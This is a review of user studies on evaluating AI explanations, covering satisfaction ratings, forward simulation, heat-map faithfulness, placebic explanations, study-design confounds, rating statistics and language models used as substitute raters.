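Preference studies show people two explanations side by side and ask which is better. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 online shoppers to compare two kinds of explanation for detecting fake product reviews. One highlighted words in the review. The other, written by ChatGPT, listed reasons, such as the reviewer calling the product a Christmas gift for a daughter and then a birthday gift for a son. The shoppers compared the two for six reviews, on a scale coded from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). They preferred the text on all six qualities in the questionnaire, with scores ranging from 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.31 for understandability down to 0.83 for mental effort.

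These six results are closer to two independent ones. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust correlated with each of them at 0.95 or more, so people evidently don't judge trust and understanding separately just because they appear under separate headings. Naveed and colleagues link these high correlations to halo effects, in which a person's overall impression influences every answer. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other ratings, at between 0.21 and 0.35.

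The shoppers' preference is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Naveed and colleagues based the text explanations on clues that ten interviewees used to spot fake reviews, and deliberately didn't try to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The highlighted words came from a different classifier. Yet shoppers also rated the text higher on understandability, which included a statement that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. The ratings of decision support had a similar weakness, because shoppers judged whether an explanation had helped them make a better decision and the researchers didn't measure whether it had.

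### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation scores how well people predict a model's output instead of asking for their opinion, but the test is easy to design badly. LIME's display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability, so people can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early version that avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked with two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

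The students first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted its output on new inputs. Then they studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. The benefit of the explanations is

gain = accuracy after seeing explanations − accuracy before

Hase and Bansal also chose the test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. A student who ignored the model and gave the true answer would score 50%.

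In a second test, counterfactual simulation, the students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. One input was the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classified as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with a similar word but kept "funny moment". LIME had marked "funny" and "moment" as the positive words, which suggested that the output would stay the same, and it did. Another method, Anchor, explained a different positive review with the single word "bittersweet". The edit removed that word, so the explanation no longer helped the students predict the output.

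Most of the explanations didn't clearly help. Only two of the 20 comparisons showed a significant gain, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 points across both tests, and a method based on prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points.

The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did". On the income data, LIME had the highest rating (5.36) and the largest gain. A composite of four methods had the second-highest rating (5.10) but a gain of 0.3 points, while a method that traced the model's decision boundary was rated 4.61 and had a gain of 5.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly in the counterfactual test.

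Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this finding doesn't rule out a link between ratings and success. For the film reviews, a rating one point higher went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. If the true figure were 5 points and the trend were steady, accuracy would be 30 points higher with the best-rated explanations than with the worst-rated ones, which would be a strong relationship. Hase and Bansal did show that researchers had been relying on a link that nobody had demonstrated.

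### When part of the explanation is wrong

Baer and colleagues wanted to know how faithful an explanation has to be to help people. This is hard to test with a real model, because the true explanation is unknown, so they invented both the data and the "AI". Their 200 participants looked at curves, each a randomly wandering line with one added peak (class A) or valley (class B) that took up 15% of the curve's length.

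The random line had peaks and valleys about the same size as the added peak or valley, so people couldn't easily pick out the added one by eye. They also couldn't rely on prior knowledge, as they can with photographs of birds, so they needed the heat map to know where to look. The heat map didn't reveal the class, because the position of the added peak or valley was unrelated to it. People still had to work out that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B.

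One group got heat maps centred on the bump. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the highlighted area sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump. The colours and general appearance stayed the same. Each participant made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
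|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% could be chance, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because people were already close to guessing. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, but many of the others stayed near chance, so even a fully faithful explanation was not much use to them. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right.

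Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the satisfaction scale. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. The ratings were therefore somewhat sensitive to correctness, but more than a third of the people in groups that scored close to chance believed they understood.

Within the 100% group, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups most correlations were close to zero. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Someone who guesses 20 times will score 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of

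√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

The standard deviations at 70% and 55% correctness were only slightly larger than chance alone would produce. Most of the differences between people in those groups were therefore due to luck, and usefulness ratings can't be expected to correlate with differences that are due to luck.

That doesn't explain the 85% group, where scores varied much more. A likely reason is that the heat maps looked equally convincing in every group, so people could judge them only by whether they seemed to work. With a correct heat map, a person who found the rule repeatedly saw the feedback confirm it. With a shifted one, part of the highlighted area was irrelevant, and a person could settle on a coherent but wrong idea, such as a rising trend, and feel they understood. Even in the 100% group, the link appeared mainly among people who predicted well.

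These analyses were exploratory, though. With about 50 people in a group, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of almost ±0.3, so the difference between the 100% and 85% groups may be due to chance. If it is real, ratings are most informative when the researcher already knows the explanations are correct and so has the least need for ratings.

The experiment also showed a limit of forward simulation. Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct heat maps, only 12 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, but a good simulation score doesn't guarantee that a person could explain the model to someone else.

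### Self-explanations and confidence

People's feelings and their performance can differ more when the explanation is fluent text. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (a language model from 2023), and a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted the model's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase they also saw the model's self-explanation or reasoning trace for the first question.

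Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Unless very few answers changed between the phases, an accuracy difference this small could easily be luck, so Hong and Roth's conclusion that the explanations improved people's accuracy seems too strong. No group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the much larger rise in confidence may come from having a second look.

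The results also depended on the kind of follow-up. When the researchers had added a relevant fact to the original question, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.82. When they had changed one of its assumptions, accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.40 but was worse than guessing in both phases. Accuracy hardly changed on follow-ups written freely by language models.

The volunteers' written reasons help explain this. Explanations worked when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up. One explanation mentioned that some American pupils qualify for free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer used this to predict that the model would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite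 this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

They also had language models make the predictions. The self-explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions the volunteers had answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A researcher who had tested only language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

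### Three ways of judging a saliency map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, performance and mathematical metrics in one study. Each of the 166 participants, nearly all graduates in information or communication technology, saw saliency maps from one of three methods. Grad-CAM colours broad regions of the image, Guided Backpropagation mostly picks out edges, and LIME cuts out whole sections.

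The tasks closely match the last two statements of the satisfaction scale. For each of 12 classes, such as ostriches, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the classifier got right. Then they predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. At the end they filled in the satisfaction scale and answered questions about trust.

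| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about further photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical metrics on which it was best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the three methods, so anyone using only the satisfaction scale would have called them equal. Grad-CAM did best on both tasks, although its lead over Guided Backpropagation on the second could be chance. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics, so choosing by the metrics alone would probably have meant picking the wrong method for these tasks.

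Grad-CAM's advantage was small, however, at two or three percentage points. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped. Satisfaction ratings may also have failed to reflect the difference because each participant saw only one method and couldn't compare it with the others.

Kares and colleagues also looked at whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well on a metric. For deletion, a metric that blacks out pixels in order of importance and measures how fast the model's confidence falls, better scores went with better estimates for two of the three methods. Several other metrics showed the reverse, with better scores going with worse estimates. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, so one or two unusual classes could produce an association in either direction.

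### Explanations that explain nothing

A placebic explanation takes the place of a reason without giving one, much as a placebo takes the place of a drug. The term goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. If satisfaction ratings measure the quality of an explanation, people should rate placebic explanations lower than informative ones.

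Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried this with chess puzzles. During practice, an AI agent recommended the best move. One group got no explanation, and another got placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the players already knew. A third got what the researchers call actionable explanations, which contain information a person can reuse, for instance that the move attacks the king and a rook at once. All three groups then solved puzzles without help.

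Average satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups. On the test puzzles, players who had seen actionable explanations scored higher than those who had seen placebic ones. This result is shaky because the researchers kept only 208 of 371 attempts and left out unfinished puzzles, even though failing to finish a puzzle is a sign of not having learned much.

The same three researchers ran a cleaner experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), in which 189 people had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security benefits. An online calculator supplied the right answers, so participants were learning to predict its output. A placebic explanation might be that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money. An actionable one would also include the reasoning that the person has a long lifespan and should therefore claim later, for higher monthly payments.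 Participants practised on ten cases with explanations, then took a test of ten more without them.

People who had seen actionable explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice in the test, compared with 3.05 for placebic explanations and 2.87 for no explanation. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was significant. Placebic explanations were no better than no explanation, and the researchers could rule out a difference of half a year or more between those two groups.

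Yet people were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were actionable or placebic, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the practice session didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebic explanations to please people more than no explanation, but they didn't in either experiment. The evidence suggests that people who like an explanation may not have noticed that it is empty. It doesn't support the popular idea that any explanation will please people.

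Agreement with statements like "I enjoyed the AI agent" had almost no relation to test errors (a correlation of −0.07). Agreement that the explanations had helped with understanding the cases had a correlation of −0.32, so people who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful. That seems to favour asking about help over asking about enjoyment. But participants saw their errors after each test question, before filling in the survey, so they may simply have been reporting how well they knew they had done. Helpfulness ratings were somewhat higher for actionable explanations than for placebic ones, but the difference was not significant.

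### The case for satisfaction

Naveed and colleagues argue that explanations for the general public have to make sense in the terms people already use, and that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A more practical version of the argument is that people ignore explanations they dislike. Participants in an experiment are paid to look at heat maps, but a shopper in a hurry can scroll past them. An explanation that would do well in a simulation test can't help people who don't read it.

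Satisfaction is worth measuring alongside performance because, if two explanations teach people equally well, the one they prefer is the better choice. Ratings of mental effort may be especially worth collecting, since they were the only ratings in the fake-review study that didn't just reflect a general impression.

The argument still doesn't show that people who are satisfied with an explanation understand it. At most, satisfaction leads people to read an explanation, and the placebic explanations of Social Security show that reading one may have little effect. If people do pay more attention to explanations they like, a misleading explanation will do more harm when it is appealing.

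None of these experiments tested whether people ignore explanations they dislike. An experiment could easily test this by making the explanation optional and recording who opens it and how long they spend on it. The 2018 survey lists such engagement as a measure of usefulness, and this engagement would be better evidence that people will read an explanation than their agreement that it was satisfying.

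## Study design choices that change the ratings

Many design choices affect a study's results, including whether people have to look at an explanation or can skip it. Small details of the interface can matter too. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people marked the words that justified an answer, and the words they chose depended heavily on whether they could mark several at once. Anyone comparing ratings from before and after a model was retrained has to keep all such choices the same, although some choices give misleading ratings even then.

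### Simplified tasks

Few researchers can test explanations on doctors or fraud analysts at work, so most use a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the real one. A common proxy is forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared forward simulation with a real task, in which people decided whether food was more than 30% fat with help from an AI that gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. The proxy results did not predict the results of the real task. People doing the real task also rated one AI system as more helpful and trustworthy, although they performed significantly better with the other.

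A likely reason is that the two tasks reward different behaviour. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and its explanations make its answer obvious. Someone who always follows the explanation will score 100% at predicting the AI's answer but only 75% at the real decision. To do better at the decision, they would have to notice the AI's mistakes. An explanation that makes people less critical could therefore raise their prediction score and lower their decision score.

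The choice of proxy task can change a study's conclusions. Earlier researchers had found that people predict a model's outputs better when the model uses fewer features. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, recruited similar participants and also used housing prices, but asked which of two models was more accurate. They varied the number of features in the explanation from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that it made a difference. Fewer features may therefore help people predict a model's outputs without helping them choose between models.

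In a study of a real task described by AIhub, fraud analysts used three popular attribution methods (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter), and none of them improved the analysts' decisions over the baseline. The study was hard to organise because the analysts had to take time away from their normal work. As a compromise, Rong and colleagues recommend proxy tasks that stay close to the real ones.

### Seeing one system or several

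The next choice is whether each person sees one system or several. Schuff and colleagues showed each person only one. The systems answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which a model reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, gives an answer and picks out the sentences that support it as its explanation. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by joint-F1, an automatic score for how well the answer and the sentences match the ones human annotators chose.

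The study covered ten real systems and five artificial ones. One of the artificial systems returned the annotators' answers and sentences, and others returned random ones. Each of 75 crowd workers rated 25 questions from a single system, so every system had five raters. For each question, they rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the model reached it. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it took.

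The human and automatic rankings differed considerably. The annotators' own answers and sentences rank first on joint-F1 by definition, but they ranked ninth on usability in the published table (eighth in the paper's text). People rated the system slightly more usable when it showed every sentence from all the articles instead of just the relevant ones. Among the real systems, S2G-large ranked third on usability and fourth on joint-F1, but last on an automatic score for how closely the explanation was tied to the answer. FE2H on ALBERT was the best real system on every ranking.

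To compare the rankings more generally, Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of systems and computes

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

Most of the correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below a τ of 0.5, the level at which two rankings agree on 75% of pairs. Automatic scores for the answer correlated with people's ratings of whether the answer was correct, but no automatic score for the explanation matched any particular human rating.

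The usability ranking is less reliable than it looks, though. People rated usability only once, so each system's score is an average of just five numbers. The systems from second to tenth place all scored between 0.83 and 0.90. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is a guess, then the difference between two systems has a standard error of

0.15 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.09

and most of that order could be chance. Raters also apply different standards. One participant wrote, "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." When each person sees only one system, a strict rater lowers that system's score and no other's. The ratings are good enough to pick out obvious failures, since the system that combined random answers with the correct sentences scored only 0.21.

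Noisy ratings also weaken correlations, so noise may explain some of the disagreement with the automatic scores, though probably not all of it. Schuff and colleagues cite a large study of explanations for answers about images in which the best of ten automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings. In another study the best of 11 reached 0.39, while two different human ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Schuff and colleagues' finding that joint-F1 became less informative over time is harder to trust. Among systems submitted within 12 months of each other, its correlation with human ratings fell from moderately positive to negative. But they had human ratings for only ten real systems over about three years, so each 12-month window contained just a few.

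Having each participant rate every condition keeps strict raters from skewing the comparison and makes differences easier to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, asked 38 people to classify iris flowers with a LIME explanation, with similar examples or with no explanation. Every participant saw all three conditions, and they rated "no explanation" significantly lower on all five statements. In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, where each player saw only one condition, satisfaction didn't differ significantly between players with and without explanations. Part of the contrast is due to wording, because Wang and colleagues had people rate statements about "this explanation" even when there wasn't one, which invites a low score.

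Side-by-side comparison is better for testing whether people can tell two explanations apart, while showing each system to a separate group is better for estimating how satisfied real users would be. People who see several systems can learn the task from one and do better with the next, so researchers shuffle the order. They may also notice differences that would never matter to a user who sees only one system.

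### Correct and incorrect outputs

Researchers also have to decide which of the model's outputs to show. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports a study in which 136 people worked with an AI that answered questions about short texts. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants saw saliency maps over the text, made by an algorithm or by other people, while others saw written explanations or no explanation. Participants rated explanations of correct answers as more helpful, higher in quality and less mentally demanding than explanations of wrong answers.

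The share of correct outputs in the sample can by itself make one model's explanations look better than another's. Suppose people give an average of 4 points to explanations of correct answers and 3 points to explanations of wrong ones. With a random sample of outputs, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9, and one that is right 60% of the time will score 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6, even though the explanation method is equally good for both. Showing raters the same number of correct and incorrect outputs from each model removes this difference.

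The choice of outputs shown to participants can reverse the relationship between ratings and performance. In a study by Pafla and colleagues, participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations generally did worse. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who used it had the highest average performance (the differences between groups weren't significant). The AI was wrong half the time, which, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge, gave an advantage to participants who distrusted it. If all its answers had been correct, participants who accepted everything would have done best, and trust would have looked like a sign of understanding.

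Wang and colleagues chose six flowers for which both explanation methods pointed to the right species, so their study could show whether people follow a good explanation but not whether they would reject a bad one.

### Experts, lay people and chatbots

Experts who are asked to judge explanations may not judge what the researcher wants to measure. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 computer science students with 22 doctors. Participants saw an image with a highlighted area and a score for how faithful the explanation was to the model, then said whether they would recommend the model. The researchers invented the scores and drew the highlights by hand so that they could combine a high or low score with a sensible or senseless highlight.

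One study gave doctors and students three classification tasks. The first was to tell two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays, which doctors can do and students can't. For the second, the researchers taught only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which made the students the experts. For the third, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and expected no difference between the groups. Doctors and students differ in many ways besides medical knowledge, and the butterfly tasks separate the effect of knowledge from those other differences.

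Experts tended to base their trust on whether the highlight matched what they knew, even when the score indicated that the explanation was unfaithful. Lay people tended to rely on the score. The result for experts was statistically significant in every test, but the result for lay people was not. One reason may be that Han and colleagues counted people as lay only if they had classified all four images in a task wrongly. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of doing that, so these groups may have been very small. Lay people's reliance on the score is also not very surprising, because they had little else to go on.

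Experts are the right people to judge whether a label or a reason is correct about the subject, but a study that asks doctors whether they trust a model that comes with explanations may mostly measure how plausible the explanations seem.

Most studies use paid online workers rather than doctors or students, and some of these workers now get help from chatbots. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from a popular recruitment platform said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw evidence of language models in up to 45% of submissions. Some answers included phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

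Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, which found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating such data. Two of the researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits participants, although an outside researcher called the analysis rigorous. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because it may be common for people to paste survey questions into a chatbot while programs that fill in whole surveys on their own are still rare.

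Ratings of explanations that come from chatbots can look like good data. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* also compared text by people with text by language models, and found that the models' answers were more alike and more positive. If the same is true of their ratings, a study with many chatbot users will find high ratings and strong agreement between participants. The usual attention checks were designed to catch people who don't read the question, so they can miss people who give it to a chatbot. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used a better check on 928 Prolific participants in 2025, which flagged people who pasted text or typed far fewer keys than their answer needed. But a rating from 1 to 5 takes only a click, so keystrokes can't reveal where it came from. Asking for a short typed reason with some of the ratings would at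 least give researchers some typing to check.

### When the model's accuracy affects the ratings

Comparing explanations of two models is difficult because people may be rating the models rather than the explanations. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, separated the two by pairing each of three levels of model accuracy with each of three kinds of explanation. The models classified tweets as offensive or not. One was right 97% of the time and another 76%. The third was right only 3% of the time because the researchers had retrained the best model's network with all the labels swapped.

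The faithful explanations highlighted the four words that most influenced the model's verdict, and the unfaithful ones highlighted four random words. To check this, the researchers cut each tweet down to its highlighted words and ran the model again. The model gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time with the faithful words and between 72% and 77% of the time with the random words, where chance would be 50%.

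Of the 327 people who took part, 286 gave valid answers, or about 32 for each of the nine combinations. Each person classified 15 tweets alone, then classified the same tweets again with one of the systems and filled in a questionnaire. The table gives the average ratings.

| Model accuracy | Highlighted words | Trust | Perceived understanding | Perceived predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
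| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The model's accuracy affected ratings more than the faithfulness of its explanations. With faithful explanations, perceived understanding was 3.9 for the best model and 2.5 for the worst, although the explanations were about equally faithful. People also rated the worst model one point lower on predictability, even though it gives the opposite answer to the best model and is therefore exactly as predictable.

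Faithfulness had a clear effect only for the model with intermediate accuracy, where replacing the faithful words with random ones lowered perceived understanding by 0.9 points. The difference was 0.2 for the most accurate model and zero for the least accurate. So if retraining raises a model's accuracy from 76% to 97% and bad explanations no longer lower the ratings, the new explanations aren't necessarily better. People may have stopped paying attention to them because the model is nearly always right.

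The experiment has a confound, because random words are both unfaithful and likely to look silly. The drop of 0.9 points could be a reaction to how silly they look. Papenmeier and colleagues point out that they didn't test explanations that look sensible but are unfaithful. Such explanations might not have lowered the ratings.

People's behaviour also differed from the trust they reported. Reported trust in the 97%-accurate model was highest without an explanation, but people were more likely to change a correct answer to the model's wrong one if they saw faithful highlights (36% of opportunities) than if they saw random highlights (17%) or none (6%). The model made so few errors that each person had at most about one such opportunity, so these percentages represent roughly 11, 5 and 2 people.

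### How well people do with an empty explanation

A test score is hard to interpret without a chance baseline, which researchers often assume to be 50% when there are two options. Dinu and colleagues measured it. Ten times each, their 796 participants had to pick the better of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York, using bar charts of each model's most important features. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate.

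The charts came from SHAP, from two simple regression models called ridge and lasso, or from a random generator, whose charts served as a placebo. About half the participants saw a "dense" dataset of 19 numerical features, and the others saw a "sparse" one with eight more features, most of them yes-or-no categories. The table shows the share of correct choices, with the difference from the placebo in brackets.

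| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% (+5.6) | 46.7% (−13.5) |
| Lasso | 54.1% (+4.6) | 54.3% (−5.9) |
| SHAP | 52.6% (+3.1) | 69.5% (+9.3) |

On the sparse data, people shown meaningless charts picked the better model 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants went by the error figure displayed with each model, although the instructions told them not to. The better model had the lower displayed error in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, so anyone following this rule would score 50% on the dense data and 60% on the sparse data. The match is very close, but this explanation requires almost everyone to have followed the rule. If half of them had guessed, the sparse score would have been about 55%. Dinu and colleagues say the idea needs its own experiment.

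Measuring scores against a placebo instead of guessing changes the conclusions. Lasso's scores on the two datasets are almost identical, and both look a little better than guessing. Compared with the placebo, lasso helped slightly on the dense data and did harm on the sparse data. SHAP's 69.5% looks like a gain of almost 20 points over guessing, but participants could achieve about half of that without any explanation. Comparisons between two models have the same problem because the chance baseline can differ between them. In at least one study of vision models, correcting for this difference reverses the ranking.

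Researchers can use a group with no explanation to test whether having the explanation is better than not having it. They can use a placebo group, which sees something that looks the same but lacks the explanation's information, to test whether that information made the difference.

### Analysing the ratings

Before averaging ratings, researchers usually check whether the raters agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

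κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people each call 95% of an explanation's elements correct and agree on 92% of them. If they had answered independently, they would have agreed on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16, which is poor. Kappa can only be calculated from items that both people rated. In the question-answering study, each person rated 25 questions from a pool of 100, so two people rating the same system had only about six questions in common.

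High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, because they can all make the same mistake or like the same empty explanation. Low agreement can have causes other than carelessness. Schuff and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it, and that we should expect agreement only among similar users. If doctors and students disagree about an explanation, that disagreement is the most interesting result, and averaging their ratings hides it.

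Studies with many conditions also need to correct for multiple comparisons. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, if none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The result should be 0.05 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.0014, but their paper prints 0.0001. If they applied the printed threshold, their positive results also pass the correct one, but they may have dismissed some real effects among the lay people. Papenmeier and colleagues corrected too little, because they compared all 36 pairs of their nine conditions but divided the threshold by only nine.

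A common and more serious mistake is to treat every rating as a separate piece of evidence. The 796 participants in the Airbnb study made 7,960 choices, but ten choices by one person aren't independent, and neither are hundreds of choices about one listing. Dinu and colleagues dealt with this by treating both people and items as samples from larger populations:

P(correct) = logistic(person's ability + item's easiness + effects of the explanation, the data and so on)

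The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Each person and each item gets its own value, and the model estimates how much those values vary. Even the low end of the estimate for the standard deviation across items, 0.59 on the logistic scale, is larger than nearly all of the other effects, including most of those for the choice of explanation.

The number of items limits how much a researcher can gain by recruiting more people. With ten items, the average easiness has a standard error of at least 0.59 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.19, or nearly 5 percentage points for scores around 50%, no matter how many people take part. Testing every explanation on the same items cancels some of this error, but not the part that comes from an explanation suiting some items better than others. For the same number of ratings, a study with 100 people and 50 items will often be more informative than one with 500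 people and ten items.

Researchers who collect several ratings must also decide whether to combine them. Schuff and colleagues advise against averaging and suggest sorting systems into levels, with the top level containing every system that no other system beats on every measure. When they sorted 15 systems this way using six human measures, eight were in the top level, including one that gave random answers. It seems better to choose one main measure before the study and report the others separately.

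### Language models as substitute raters

Because human studies are slow and expensive, researchers have started to give the same tasks to language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports the largest test so far, in which 14 models repeated adapted versions of five human studies. The average Spearman's rank correlation between people's and models' rankings of the explanations was 0.65, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

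| What the human study measured | What it compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule from explained examples | Counterfactual, causal or no explanations | 0.71 |
| Accuracy with AI advice | Advice with similar examples, advice with feature scores, or no advice | 0.67 |
| Interest in a recommended film | Six conditions, one without an explanation | 0.76 |
| Improving a medical classifier | Information about the data, the model or both | 0.57 |
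| Willingness to follow loan advice | Plans that require smaller or larger changes | 0.51 |

The choice of model mattered a lot. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.88 over the five studies, and Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.31. On the classifier task, 12 of the 14 models had positive correlations, but the other two, both recent Claude models, had correlations of −0.50.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, and with no ties the rank correlation of three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A random order would score 0.5 or better half the time. It would match the human order exactly only one time in six, so the exact matches by eight of the 14 models in the learning study are more impressive, though models trained on similar text are likely to make similar choices. The human rankings are also uncertain. In the learning study, people averaged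 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, and another group might have produced a different order. The loan figure measures whether models prefer plans that require smaller changes, as people had tended to do in the original study, so it doesn't compare models with people directly.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a ranking should survive. A language model's average score for an explanation can be far from the human average and still give the right order, provided that it is off by a similar amount for every explanation. In symbols, the order of explanations i and j is safe if

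|error for i − error for j| < |human average for i − human average for j|

Larger differences between human averages should be easier to reproduce. Across 26 comparisons, the size of the human difference had a correlation of 0.54 with the share of models that got the order right. The method failed when the task was to work out someone's profession from a short biography, because the models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference. The researchers left this task out of the main average of 0.65, which would otherwise have been somewhat lower.

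*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied that problem in detail, using fairly small language models to do forward simulation on text classifiers, with and without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. But simulators that saw only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). They could do this because some of the same texts are hard for both language models and classifiers.

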